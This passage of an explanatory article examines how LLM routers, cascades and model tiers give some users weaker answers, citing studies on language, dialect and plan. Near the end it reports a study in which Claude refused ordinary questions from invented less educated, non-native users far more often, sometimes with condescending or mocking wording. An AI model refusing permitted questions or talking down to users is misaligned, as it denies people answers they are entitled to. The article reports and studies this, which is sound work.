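Luna also scored between the old default, GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol on OpenAI's health tests. On HealthBench, a general test of health answers, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4, Luna 53.3 and Sol 55.0. On HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks for clinicians, the scores were 38.4, 44.1 and 54.0. Luna's gain over GPT-5.5 Instant was about half of Sol's on the first test and just over a third on the second. A patient's question about a painkiller is closer to what HealthBench covers than to the clinicians' tasks.

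These figures suggest OpenAI was right about people who never use the model menu. They don't show how people who used to pick Thinking for hard questions fared. That depends on whether Luna with extra time does better than the older reasoning model, but OpenAI compared Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant instead.

Free users also benefit from unlimited chat. If the first answer is vague, they can ask again, add a symptom or paste in the text of a medicine leaflet without running out of messages. 杨 argues that free plans already offer more intelligence than most ordinary users need. That may well be true for most questions, but people with unusual or difficult questions have the most to lose from a weaker model.

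### Plans are a poor guide to income

Poorer people are plausibly less likely to subscribe, and therefore more likely to get Luna. But a person's plan is a weak measure of how much money they have. A surgeon who uses ChatGPT twice a month has little reason to pay for it, and a student may have Sol through a university.

OpenAI's list of plans doesn't break down users by income, country or age, so it can't show whether the cheap tier is used mainly by people with few alternatives. Answering that would require data on who uses each plan and what they use it for. A free user who can call a doctor is in a very different position from one who can't, even though both get the same model.

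Age is a partial exception to sorting by plan. OpenAI places extra restrictions on what its models may say to users it believes are under 18, but the user's plan still determines whether they get Luna or Sol.

### A game between the provider and the user

Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, uses a two-player mathematical model to study when a provider that wants to save money would choose the same LLM as the user. The provider has a standard LLM and a reasoning LLM, and the user has one task. The reasoning LLM costs more and takes longer, but it's more likely to succeed.

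The provider moves first. It decides which model gets the task and, if that is the standard one, how often a failure leads to escalation. The user sees this policy and decides whether to try again after a failure or give up. The user has paid a fixed subscription, so another try costs only time. The payoffs are

user's benefit = V × chance of eventual success − total waiting time,

provider's cost = total cost of computation + P × chance that the user gives up.

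V is the value of a solution to the user, measured here in seconds of waiting. P is what the provider expects to lose when a user abandons a task, because that user may cancel their subscription.

A made-up example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose a solution is worth 100 seconds of waiting, and the models perform as follows:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per try | 1 cent | 4 cents |
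| Wait per try | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Chance of success per try | 20% | 75% |
| Average tries until success | 5 | 1.33 |
| Average cost until success | 5 cents | 5.33 cents |
| Average wait until success | 50 seconds | 27 seconds |

Each try with the standard model takes the user 10 seconds and has a 20% chance of completing a task worth 100 seconds to them, so its expected value is 20 seconds. Trying again is therefore always worthwhile, as it is with the reasoning model. Since the user will keep trying until the task is done, the provider only has to compare each model's average cost until success. It picks the standard model, which saves it a third of a cent but makes the user wait almost twice as long.

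Escalating after the first failure would not save the provider money. It would pay 1 cent for the first try and then, in the 80% of cases that fail, an average of 5.33 cents for the reasoning model. The total is about 5.27 cents, which lies between the costs of the two simpler policies. This always happens when users keep trying. Writing c for the cost of a try and p for its chance of success, with 1 for the standard model and 2 for the reasoning model, the cost of escalating after one failure is

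c₁ + (1 − p₁)(c₂ / p₂) = p₁(c₁ / p₁) + (1 − p₁)(c₂ / p₂).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two models' costs until success, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The best policy is therefore static, meaning that the provider picks one model for the task and doesn't switch.

A static policy is also best when users don't think either model is worth a second try, so they leave after one failure whatever the provider does. In the example, the reasoning model costs 3 cents more and raises the chance of success by 55 percentage points, so the provider should use it only if it loses more than about 5.5 cents when a user abandons a task.

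Mahmood finds exceptions when only one of the models is worth the wait. If a solution were worth only 40 seconds of waiting to the user, a try with the standard model would be worth 8 seconds but take 10, so the user would give up unless the chance of reaching the reasoning model was high enough. When losing the user is expensive, the provider's cheapest policy is to escalate just often enough to keep the user from leaving. With the numbers in the table, the provider would escalate about 13% of failures.

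This seems to contradict the evidence that cascades save money because the two rest on different assumptions. In Mahmood's game, a failure provides no information about the task, and a second try with the same model is as likely to work as the first. Real models often fail repeatedly on the same hard question, which is a good reason to pass it to another model. A static policy can also send different tasks to different models if the router estimates the chance of success and the value to the user separately for each task, as Mahmood suggests.

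### When slower service saves money

The provider can also save money by making its models slower. Suppose an abandoned task costs it only 2 cents. If the provider slowed the standard model from 10 seconds to just over 20, the user would leave after the first failure because another try would no longer be worth the wait. The provider would pay 1 cent for the first try and lose 2 cents in the 80% of cases that fail, for an average cost of 2.6 cents instead of 5. The user's chance of getting a solution would fall from near certainty to 20%.

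In general, slowing the service pays when P is less than the lower of the two models' average costs until success, which is 5 cents here. Mahmood describes this as a hidden price increase, because a provider that can't raise its subscription fee can still discourage people from using what they paid for. The paper gives no evidence that any company does this, and OpenAI's removal of the router made answers faster.

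The game does help explain why people could disagree about that removal. If a free user finds the quick model worth the wait but the reasoning model too slow, sending everything to the quick model can be best for both the user and the provider, which is close to OpenAI's account. If only the reasoning model is worth the wait, the provider may still save money by using the quick model and letting the user give up, as long as it loses little when that happens. A fall in daily users would suggest that the first situation was common, but people with hard questions could still be in the second.

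P is hard to estimate for free users, who have no subscription to cancel. When one of them leaves, OpenAI may lose a future subscriber, but it also stops paying for that person's messages. However, The Decoder calls daily users a key measure of success for the company, which would give it a reason to keep free users.

The model leaves out competition between providers and assumes that users know the routing policy and each AI model's chance of success. As Mahmood acknowledges, companies usually hide their routing, so real users must guess from experience. The game also begins after the user has sent the first message, so it leaves out the decision whether to ask at all. Someone who knew that the standard model took more than 20 seconds and worked only a fifth of the time would not have asked.

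It also assumes that the user can tell a failure from a success. The provider learns about failures from complaints and follow-up questions. This works reasonably well when code won't run, but badly when a patient gets a confident wrong answer about taking ibuprofen with lithium, because a patient who believes the answer has no reason to complain or try again. The conversation ends after one reply from the cheaper model, just as it would have if the answer had been right.

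## Can a router keep average quality high and still fail one group?

Since complaints reveal few wrong answers, a helpline's operator has to find most of them by grading a sample. An operator who looks only at the average grade can miss failures concentrated in one type of question. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a strong model that answers every request correctly and a cheap model that is right 99% of the time. All of the cheap model's mistakes are on one type of question about drug interactions, which it always gets wrong.

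Suppose the hospital's helpline gets 10,000 questions a month, and 100 of them are about taking ibuprofen with lithium. The strong model would answer every question correctly, and the cheap model would get only those 100 wrong. An operator that wants 99% of the strong model's accuracy could then send everything to the cheap model and meet its target exactly, even though every patient who asked about ibuprofen with lithium got a wrong answer. The operator would see the same 99% if the mistakes had fallen on 100 patients at random, so it couldn't tell from that figure that one group got all the wrong answers.

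A router can fail one group without anyone intending it. Moslem and Kelleher warn that hard requests may come more often from people who write in underrepresented languages or non-standard styles. If so, a router that minimises cost will give those people worse answers. Elbakoury and colleagues add that a difficulty estimator trained mostly on majority-language text is more likely to misjudge minority-language requests, which are also too few to affect the average much.

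### A minimum for each group

Elbakoury and colleagues propose a segment floor, which is a minimum quality that each group of requests has to reach separately. The router's single condition, E[q(x, m(x))] ≥ Q_min, becomes

E[q(x, m(x)) | x is in group s] ≥ Q_s, for every group s.

Q_s is the quality floor for group s. The operator can define groups by language, region, type of question or anything else it can detect. If the average of the floors, weighted by each group's share of requests, is at least Q_min, a router that meets every floor also meets the overall target. Meeting the overall target doesn't guarantee that every floor is met, since the cheap model here scores 99% overall and 0% on lithium.

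With a floor of 95% for the lithium questions, the router would have to send at least 95 of the 100 to the strong model. This is cheap when the group is small and easy to recognise. If the strong model costs 20 times as much, sending it all 100 questions makes the total bill 19% higher than using the cheap model alone.

A segment floor is still an average, so it can hide failures inside the group. Suppose the hospital sets a floor of 95% for all questions about drug interactions, and 1 in 25 of those is about lithium. If the cheap model gets every lithium question wrong and 99.5% of the others right, the group scores 95.5% and passes. The hospital could define smaller groups, but it would have fewer graded answers for each one. With 20 answers, a single mistake moves the score by five points. The hospital would also have to think of lithium as a separate group before it could measure the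 model's accuracy on it.

The operator could instead set a minimum quality for each request and add a penalty to the router's costs whenever the expected quality falls short. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the minimum is 0.950. The strong model just meets it and costs $0.015, while the cheap model has a quality of 0.949 and costs $0.0006. At a penalty of $2 per unit of quality, the shortfall adds only $0.002, so the router still picks the cheap model. A shortfall this small does little damage, but at a penalty of $0.02 per unit, the router would pick the cheap model at any quality above 0.23, because the penalty would still be less than the $0.0144 saved.

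A floor also lets the router use any model that meets it, not only the strong one. If the hospital wants every lithium question to go to the strong model, it needs a rule requiring that.

### A cascade that corrects more of the majority's mistakes

One group's error rate can also rise relative to another's when the system reduces errors for both. In a cascade, the cheap model's high-confidence errors reach the user because the checker doesn't escalate them. Suppose 9,000 requests come from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group. The cheap model gets 10% of the majority's requests wrong and 30% of the minority's. Its confidence is high for 20% of the majority errors and 60% of the minority errors. The checker escalates the remaining errors to the strong model, which corrects them all.

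| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors by the cheap model | 900 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Errors escalated and corrected | 720 | 120 |
| Errors left | 180 (2%) | 180 (18%) |

Both groups do better than with the cheap model alone. The minority's error rate falls from 30% to 18% and the majority's from 10% to 2%, so the gap narrows from 20 percentage points to 16. But the cascade removes 80% of the majority's errors and only 40% of the minority's. Minority users were three times as likely as majority users to get a wrong answer, and with the cascade they are nine times as likely. They send a tenth of the requests, and their share of the errors grows from a quarter to a half. Someone who saw only the overall error rate, which drops from 12% to 3.6%, would probably consider the cascade an unqualified success.

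If the cheap model's error rate for a group is e, and it makes a share h of those errors confidently, the group's error rate after the cascade is e × h. The ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's grows whenever h is higher for the minority. The gap in percentage points grows only if the cascade corrects more errors per request for the majority than for the minority. With these error rates, the gap would grow if the cheap model made more than about 73% of its minority errors confidently.

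Whether the cascade is an improvement depends on what the operator used before. If it used the cheap model for everyone, the cascade improves results for both groups. If it used the strong model for everyone and switched to save money, and the strong model would have been right every time, the switch creates 360 errors, half of which affect a tenth of the users.

The example also depends on the strong model fixing both groups' errors equally well. If it corrected only half of the minority errors that reached it, the minority's final error rate would be 24% and the gap would be 22 points, wider than before the cascade.

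Madras, Pitassi and Zemel studied this problem in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which looks at systems that pass hard cases to a human. They imagine a model that is bad at detecting a rare skin cancer that lacks dark pigment, and a doctor who is even worse at it. Sending those patients to the doctor because the model is unsure would make their diagnoses less accurate. They therefore trained models to take the human's accuracy into account, with an optional penalty for unequal error rates between groups. In their experiments, which used simulated human decisions, this made the combined system more accurate or fairer.

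### When a model is confidently wrong about one group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found disproportionately many confident mistakes in the worst-served groups of five image and text datasets. They studied selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. They chose datasets on which models tend to learn shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

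As the researchers raised the threshold, average accuracy on the answered cases rose in all five datasets. Accuracy rose less for the worst-served groups, and for some it fell. On a set of sentence pairs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

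Abstaining can lower accuracy because a model's least confident answers are about as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of a group's 100 cases right, then abstains on the 40 cases it is least sure about. If it had 20 of those right and 20 wrong, it keeps 20 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so its accuracy drops from 40% to 33%. In a group where it started with 60 right answers, the same step would raise accuracy from 60% to 67%.

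Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this using the distribution of confidence across a group's cases, with confidence counted as negative when the answer is wrong. The theorem applies when the distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean. The normal distribution is one example. Under these conditions, a higher confidence threshold never lowers accuracy for a group that starts at 50% or above, and never raises it for a group that starts below 50%.

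A group can become more accurate and still fall further behind. To test for this, the researchers compared each model with a reference that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. If the model gets more than half of each group right, the worst group can match the reference at every threshold only if

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ error rate of the others / error rate of the worst group.

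f(0) measures how densely a group's cases cluster around zero confidence. Rearranged, the condition requires mistakes on the worst group to be at least as concentrated near zero confidence as mistakes on everyone else. The cascade example has the opposite pattern, since 40% of the minority's errors have low enough confidence to be escalated, compared with 80% of the majority's. The condition is also harder to meet when the groups start further apart.

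These results measure accuracy only on the cases the model answers, so they don't carry over directly to a cascade. In the group with 40 right answers out of 100, a cascade would pass the 40 uncertain cases to the strong model. If the strong model got them all right, the group would end up with 60 right answers, even though accuracy on the cases the cheap model still answered had dropped from 40% to 33%. With the same model and threshold, a group's accuracy can therefore fall under abstention but rise under escalation.

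Training a model to minimise the loss for whichever group is doing worst can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues tried this, the groups' accuracies were closer together before the model abstained on any cases, and accuracy for the worst groups then rose consistently as it abstained more. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

Without such training, abstaining does little for fairness. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, found that abstaining reduced errors but did not even out results between demographic groups. On five of its six fairness measures, the best methods never abstained. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, proved that a model answers the same share of cases from each group at every confidence threshold only if its confidence score is statistically independent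 of group membership. Changing the score can help, but in their tests on models that match images with text, the effect varied by dataset.

### Shorter sentences get weaker models

A router can treat groups differently before any model answers. In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) tested routers that sort text into three tiers by a single measure of complexity and send more complex text to stronger models. Koul set the tier boundaries using standard English texts, then checked whether two versions of the same content landed in the same tier.

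The main test used 37,704 sentences by people learning English, each paired with a corrected version. When the router measured length, 1,272 of the originals landed in a weaker tier than their corrections and 474 in a stronger one. The other 95% landed in the same tier as their corrections. An original was therefore 2.7 times as likely to land in a weaker tier as in a stronger one, but the difference was only about 2 sentences in 100.

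Koul traces the drop to missing function words, such as articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions. African American English can omit auxiliaries, which turns "when did X air" into "when X air". Both omissions shorten the text, and the router treats shorter text as simpler.

Some of the effect may come from correction itself, which often adds words. Koul also tested 988 sentences by native speakers, where 20 originals dropped a tier and 7 gained one. Koul calls this disparity much weaker. A smaller share of sentences did change tier than for learners, but the ratio of drops to gains was about the same.

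The other complexity measures reversed the result. With the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates reading difficulty from the length of words and sentences, 1,147 originals moved down a tier and 2,194 moved up one. Learners' errors and missing punctuation made their writing look harder. A router using this measure would send learners to stronger models more often, so the finding applies to routers that rely on length.

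A second test used 279 factual questions, which software rewrote in African American English and Indian English. The length-based router moved 68 of the African American English versions down and 42 up. For Indian English, it moved 101 down and 34 up. These shares are much larger than those for the learners' sentences, probably because the questions were short and similar in length, so losing one word could move a question across a boundary.

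Koul then had three models answer every version and measured how often the answers contained the correct fact:

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Claude Opus was the most accurate model for every group, but it also had the largest gaps between groups. Moving a question from the middle model to Claude Opus raised accuracy by 28 points in standard English, 23 in Indian English and 20 in African American English. Even with these exact figures, a router that spent its budget where Claude Opus adds the most accuracy would upgrade questions in standard English first, all else being equal.

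A segment floor set at the strong model's own accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups. The floor would be 48% for Indian English and 60% for standard English. A router can meet both by sending everyone to Claude Opus, but the 12-point gap would remain.

These accuracy figures call for caution because software generated the dialect versions, which may differ from how people actually write. Another reason for caution is that Koul used Claude Opus to check that each version kept its meaning, although the paper says Claude Opus was not one of the routed models. The check probably didn't create the gap, because it removed questions that Claude judged to have changed in meaning.

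### One confidence ranking for four languages

Cascades often escalate cases based on the cheap model's confidence instead of length. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The study paired a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The multiple-choice tasks covered reading comprehension, academic knowledge and sorting texts by topic. Confidence was the difference between the probabilities of the smaller model's top two answers.

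The researchers pooled the four languages and escalated the half of the questions with the lowest confidence. The share escalated differed between languages by 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points, depending on the task and model family. In the most unequal case, Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the router escalated 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones.

That gap favoured Hindi, the language that needed more help. On its own, the small Qwen3 model answered 72% of the English questions correctly and 43% of the Hindi ones. Routing raised those figures to 82% and 64%, shrinking the difference from 29 points to 17. An auditor who looked only at escalation rates might conclude that the router was unfair to English speakers.

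The router escalated English questions least often in five of the nine combinations of task and model family, Bangla questions in three, and Urdu questions in one. On average, it escalated 44% of English questions and 51–53% of those in the other languages. English speakers still got the most accurate answers, at 61% on average, compared with 48–52% for everyone else.

Hossen and colleagues also tried equal quotas, which escalate the least confident half of the questions in each language separately. This removed the gap in escalation by design, and average accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the pooled ranking in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, the pooled ranking was more accurate by 0.69 points in one, and equal quotas were more accurate by 0.38 points in the other.

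But the quotas moved escalations from languages with low accuracy to English. Accuracy rose by 1.35 points on average in English and fell by 0.36 in Urdu, which widened the gap between them from 13.2 points to 14.9. Accuracy in the worst-served language fell in five of the nine combinations, stayed the same in three and rose in one. An operator may need opposite policies depending on whether it wants equal access to the strong model or equally good answers.

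The study also offers some evidence of the confident errors in the cascade example. For each language, the researchers measured how well low confidence identified the mistakes that the larger model would fix, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On reading comprehension, Qwen3 scored 0.79 in English and between 0.62 and 0.65 in the other languages. English had the highest score in five of the six combinations outside the knowledge test. So although English got fewer escalations, a larger share of them tended to go to questions where the larger model would help.

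On the knowledge test, confidence was almost useless in every language, with an average score of 0.51. Even when the small models were most confident (the top fifth of answers), 63% to 86% of their answers were wrong. Pooled ranking did no better than random escalation for two of the three model families. An operator can't fix this by changing the quotas, because the ranking contains almost no information about which cases to escalate.

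These models were all small, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for the cheap ones and 3 to 4 billion for the "strong" ones, fewer than Koul's middle tier. On the knowledge test, the larger models got only 24–29% of the questions right. The pattern could be quite different for Luna and Sol, or for free-form answers. Escalating half of the questions also defeated much of the purpose of routing. Compared with running the larger model alone, it saved only 3% of the time for the Qwen pair and 1% for the Llama pair, partly because the router tended to escalate longer questions. At 25% escalation, routing saved at least 27% of the time, but the study doesn't report those results by language.

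### Predictors trained on English

A router that predicts success before either model answers can have a similar problem if its training examples are all in English. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages. Their predictors use a model's internal activity after it processes a question to estimate the chance that it will answer correctly.

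Predictors trained on English still distinguished easier problems from harder ones in the other nine languages, but their probabilities were less accurate. This matters when a router uses the same threshold for every language. Suppose it keeps a question on the cheap model whenever the predicted chance of success is at least 80%. If the predictor is accurate in English but overestimates by 10 points in Swahili, a Swahili question with a true chance of 70% will stay on the cheap model, while an English question with a true chance of 79% will go to the strong one. This could happen even if the router ranked the questions perfectly within each language.

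When the researchers spread the same number of training examples across all ten languages, the average calibration error fell by 38–69%, depending on the model. The resulting router cost 13% less than always using the model with the best average, and its success rate was 0.7% higher. An operator who knows which languages its users write in may be able to improve the router for those users without paying for more training examples, though it would still need graded answers in those languages.

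### Routers that aim for fairness

Some designers build fairness into the router's goal. *Fair and carbon-aware LLM routing for web services* (Li et al., 2026) does this for regions and languages, but not for dialects of English. According to Koul, the paper argues that routing to save energy can give some users worse service, and it adds a constraint on how quality is distributed.

Xu (2026), in *FairTutor*, applies the idea to payment tiers in AI tutoring. A cheap model drafts each answer and an evaluator scores it on criteria such as correctness and clarity. The system then accepts the draft, revises it or escalates the question to GPT-5. Xu defines the gap between tiers as the average quality that a student with a premium service would get, minus the average for a student on a budget. The router's stated goal is to maximise

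average quality − λ × average cost − γ × gap,

where λ and γ set the weight on cost and on the gap.

The budget router can't change premium quality, so shrinking the gap is the same as raising the budget students' average. With the gap term, the goal is equivalent to maximising (1 + γ) × average quality − λ × average cost, which is an ordinary trade-off between quality and cost with more weight on quality. This can make the budget tier better overall, but it doesn't protect any particular group of students within it.

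The tested system used rules with fixed thresholds instead of optimising this goal directly. It scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for premium tutoring and 4.40 for the cheap model alone. It cost 72% less than premium tutoring, not counting the evaluator. Xu used 50 artificial questions, and GPT-5 was both the premium tutor and the final judge, though a second judge ranked the systems in the same order.

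A simpler router in the same test sent questions to GPT-5 according to their estimated difficulty. This raised average quality from 4.40 to 4.54, but the share of answers within half a point of premium quality fell from 78% to 72%. That is a difference of only three questions, so it could be chance, but it shows that average quality can rise while more students get a clearly worse answer.

Quality floors for each group come closer to protecting every group than an average does. *RouteNLP* (2026), which describes another cost-saving router, recommends that operators disclose which model people get, check for patterns across demographic groups, and escalate any segment whose quality falls below a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives a method for keeping each group's error rate below a set limit by making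 the model abstain more often where it errs more. If nothing else answers the questions the model declines, the group with the most abstentions gets less service. In a cascade, that group would instead get more escalations, which the operator would pay for.

### From a weaker tier to a worse answer

These audits give good evidence that the routers assigned models unequally, but much weaker evidence that people got worse answers as a result. With the content held constant, a length-based router sent learners' English to weaker models more often than it sent the corrected version, and a confidence-based router escalated requests at very different rates depending on their language.

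Koul tested this by comparing accuracy on the dialect questions in the tiers the router chose with accuracy in the tiers their standard English versions would have reached. For African American English, accuracy was 43.0% in the router's tiers and 42.3% in the standard English tiers; for Indian English, it was 34.1% and 34.8%. Neither difference was significant, and each amounts to about two questions out of 279, but a test of this size could miss a real loss of a few points. Koul suspects that the questions were too similar in length for the router to separate hard ones from easy ones, and suggests repeating the test with more varied requests.

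Hossen and colleagues did find a difference in results. With equal quotas, English speakers, who already got the best answers, would have scored 1.35 points higher on average, and the other three groups would have scored slightly lower. Neither study shows how a commercial router affects its users, because Hossen and colleagues simulated the routing from stored answers and Koul's routers were built for the experiment.

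Standard tests of routers can't fill this gap because they rarely separate users into groups. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, checked RouterBench and several other major benchmarks and found no routing results broken down by language. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) fills part of the gap by reporting how often each type of task goes to a weaker model and how well that model handles it.

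Lee ran a small test with 14 current models on 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model got 29 questions wrong that at least one other model got right. Choosing one model for each type of task fixed 21 of these errors, and also choosing by language fixed only 2 more. The type of task mattered much more than the language in this test, though each combination of the two had only 14 questions.

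Lee's results also show why a test of routing losses needs many questions. When Lee ran all 14 models twice on the same questions with identical settings, 5.4% of the scores changed, or about 16 answers per model. Most of these changes cancelled out in the averages. But an auditor comparing two tiers on a few dozen questions from one group could easily mistake this noise for a routing effect, or miss a real one.

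## What does a person lose with a weaker model, and can they tell?

Router audits mostly replay stored questions, so nobody gains or loses anything in them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, reports an experiment with people. In December 2025, the company ran a small market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, and it secretly gave some employees, chosen at random, a weaker agent.

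### Haggling through a weaker agent

The 69 volunteers worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and the researchers turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office chat system, without consulting their owners.

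The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The same people offered the same goods in every copy, so the researchers could compare what happened to a person or an item under each model.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | p-value |
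|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the effect on the chance of a sale falls just short of significance.

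These are large differences for such a small market. In the copy that counted, the agents made 186 deals, or about 5.4 per person counting both buyers and sellers, so two extra deals is a big advantage. The price differences are about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

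Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help much. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but almost entirely because their initial asking prices were higher, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. A user with Haiku probably couldn't have made up for the weaker model with instructions of this kind.

In haggling, one side's loss is the other side's gain. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the price advantages would cancel out, although the agents might close more deals. Advice works differently, because a free user's answer about lithium doesn't get worse when someone else has Sol. Anthropic didn't run a market with only Haiku agents, so we can't tell from its experiment how much of a user's loss came from having a weak agent and how much from facing stronger ones.

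### Did the losers notice?

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7. The two ends of the scale meant that the deal had cheated one side or the other, and 4 was the midpoint. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. An average near 4 could mean that most deals seemed fair, or that unfair deals favored each party about equally often.

Survey participants also saw their results from all four markets and were asked to rank them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* said in its headline that the losers "don't even notice".

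The experiment did not find that people notice a weaker agent, but it was too small to show that they don't. With 28 people, at least 20 had to prefer what Opus got them for the result to be significant. If 70% of people really did have that preference, a test of this size would miss it about half the time.

The setting also limits the results, because the participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues using money they were given. Real exchanges followed only from the market in which every agent was Opus, so nobody lost anything to a weaker agent. Project Deal's random assignment therefore provides good evidence of unequal results, but no evidence of harm. People selling a car through an agent would have more to lose and more reason to check the price.

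### Where the gap is wide and where it has nearly closed

The most detailed comparisons of advice from models in the same family are OpenAI's own tests of Luna and Sol. On HealthBench, which marks answers against a list of criteria, Luna came within two points of Sol in August. Besides the Professional version, HealthBench has a Consensus version, with criteria that doctors broadly agreed on, and a Hard version, with the questions that are hardest for models.

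The table compares the August scores that OpenAI published for the everyday chat versions with earlier scores for the versions released in June and July. The earlier scores come from LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results from OpenAI's reports.

| Test | Luna, August | Sol, August | Luna, June | Sol, June or July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.5 | | |
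| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

The gap has nearly closed on the criteria that doctors agree on. It's widest on the clinicians' tasks, at almost 10 points in August. The earlier versions were much closer, and the true gap between them may have been even smaller, because Sol's 60.5 dates from July and Luna's score from June. LLM Reference records a 3.8-point rise for one model between those dates, presumably Sol, since it's the only model with a July score. Sol would then have scored 56.7 in June, one point above Luna.

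The difference probably comes from how much the models reasoned before answering. OpenAI compared the earlier versions with its older Thinking models and the August ones with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was built for quick replies. If so, Luna with more reasoning scored slightly higher on clinicians' tasks (55.7) than Sol with less (54.0). A free user who presses the Think button might therefore recover much of what they lose by not having Sol. This is a guess based on comparing different releases, though, and the button may allow less reasoning than the tests did.

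The gap is also wide on long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to finish a difficult job without overwriting the user's changes to the files. Sol did both in 44% of cases, Terra in 37% and Luna in 32%. A long job gives a model many chances to make a mistake, so a small difference at each step can become a large difference over the whole job. If one model gets each of 20 independent steps right 98% of the time and another 96%, the first finishes the whole job correctly 67% of the time and the second 44%.

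The gap in factual errors also varied by question and was smallest on medical, legal and financial prompts. People lose little on average by using Luna for standard health advice, but they can lose a lot when they need help with a complicated job or a specialist's question.

OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and a score doesn't show which criteria a model missed. On Consensus, Luna falls short by 5.2 points and Sol by 4.5. The extra 0.7 could be a missing courtesy or, more seriously for the person who took ibuprofen with lithium, a missing instruction to go to hospital.

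### The same model can serve some people worse

The same model can also give some people worse answers than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country. They then compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography.

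On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for users who weren't native speakers of English. On 1,000 science exam questions, Claude's accuracy dropped most clearly, and GPT-4's small drop was not significant. Accuracy fell most for users in both groups.

Some of the loss came from refusals. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It told one such user that the terminology seemed outside their life experience, even though it answered the same question correctly for others. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

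These models are now old, and the method probably exaggerates the effect. Few people describe their village before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies lean on stereotypes. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations can pick up similar details, which is why the researchers were concerned. Koul's 2026 test of dialects was a different experiment, but it also found unequal accuracy within individual models, with the widest gaps in the strongest model.

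Comparing tiers is harder when a model's accuracy also differs between groups of users. Suppose the cheap model answers 70% of one group's questions correctly and 60% of another's, and the strong model answers 85% and 70%. A subscriber from the first group, using the strong model, gets 85% correct answers, while a free user from the second, using the cheap model, gets 60%. Moving the free user to the strong model would close only 10 points of that 25-point gap. The other 15 would remain because the strong model is less accurate on the second group's questions.

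### When the alternative is no AI at all

Many clinics have no AI, so they need to know whether a modest model is better than nothing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship see most patients.

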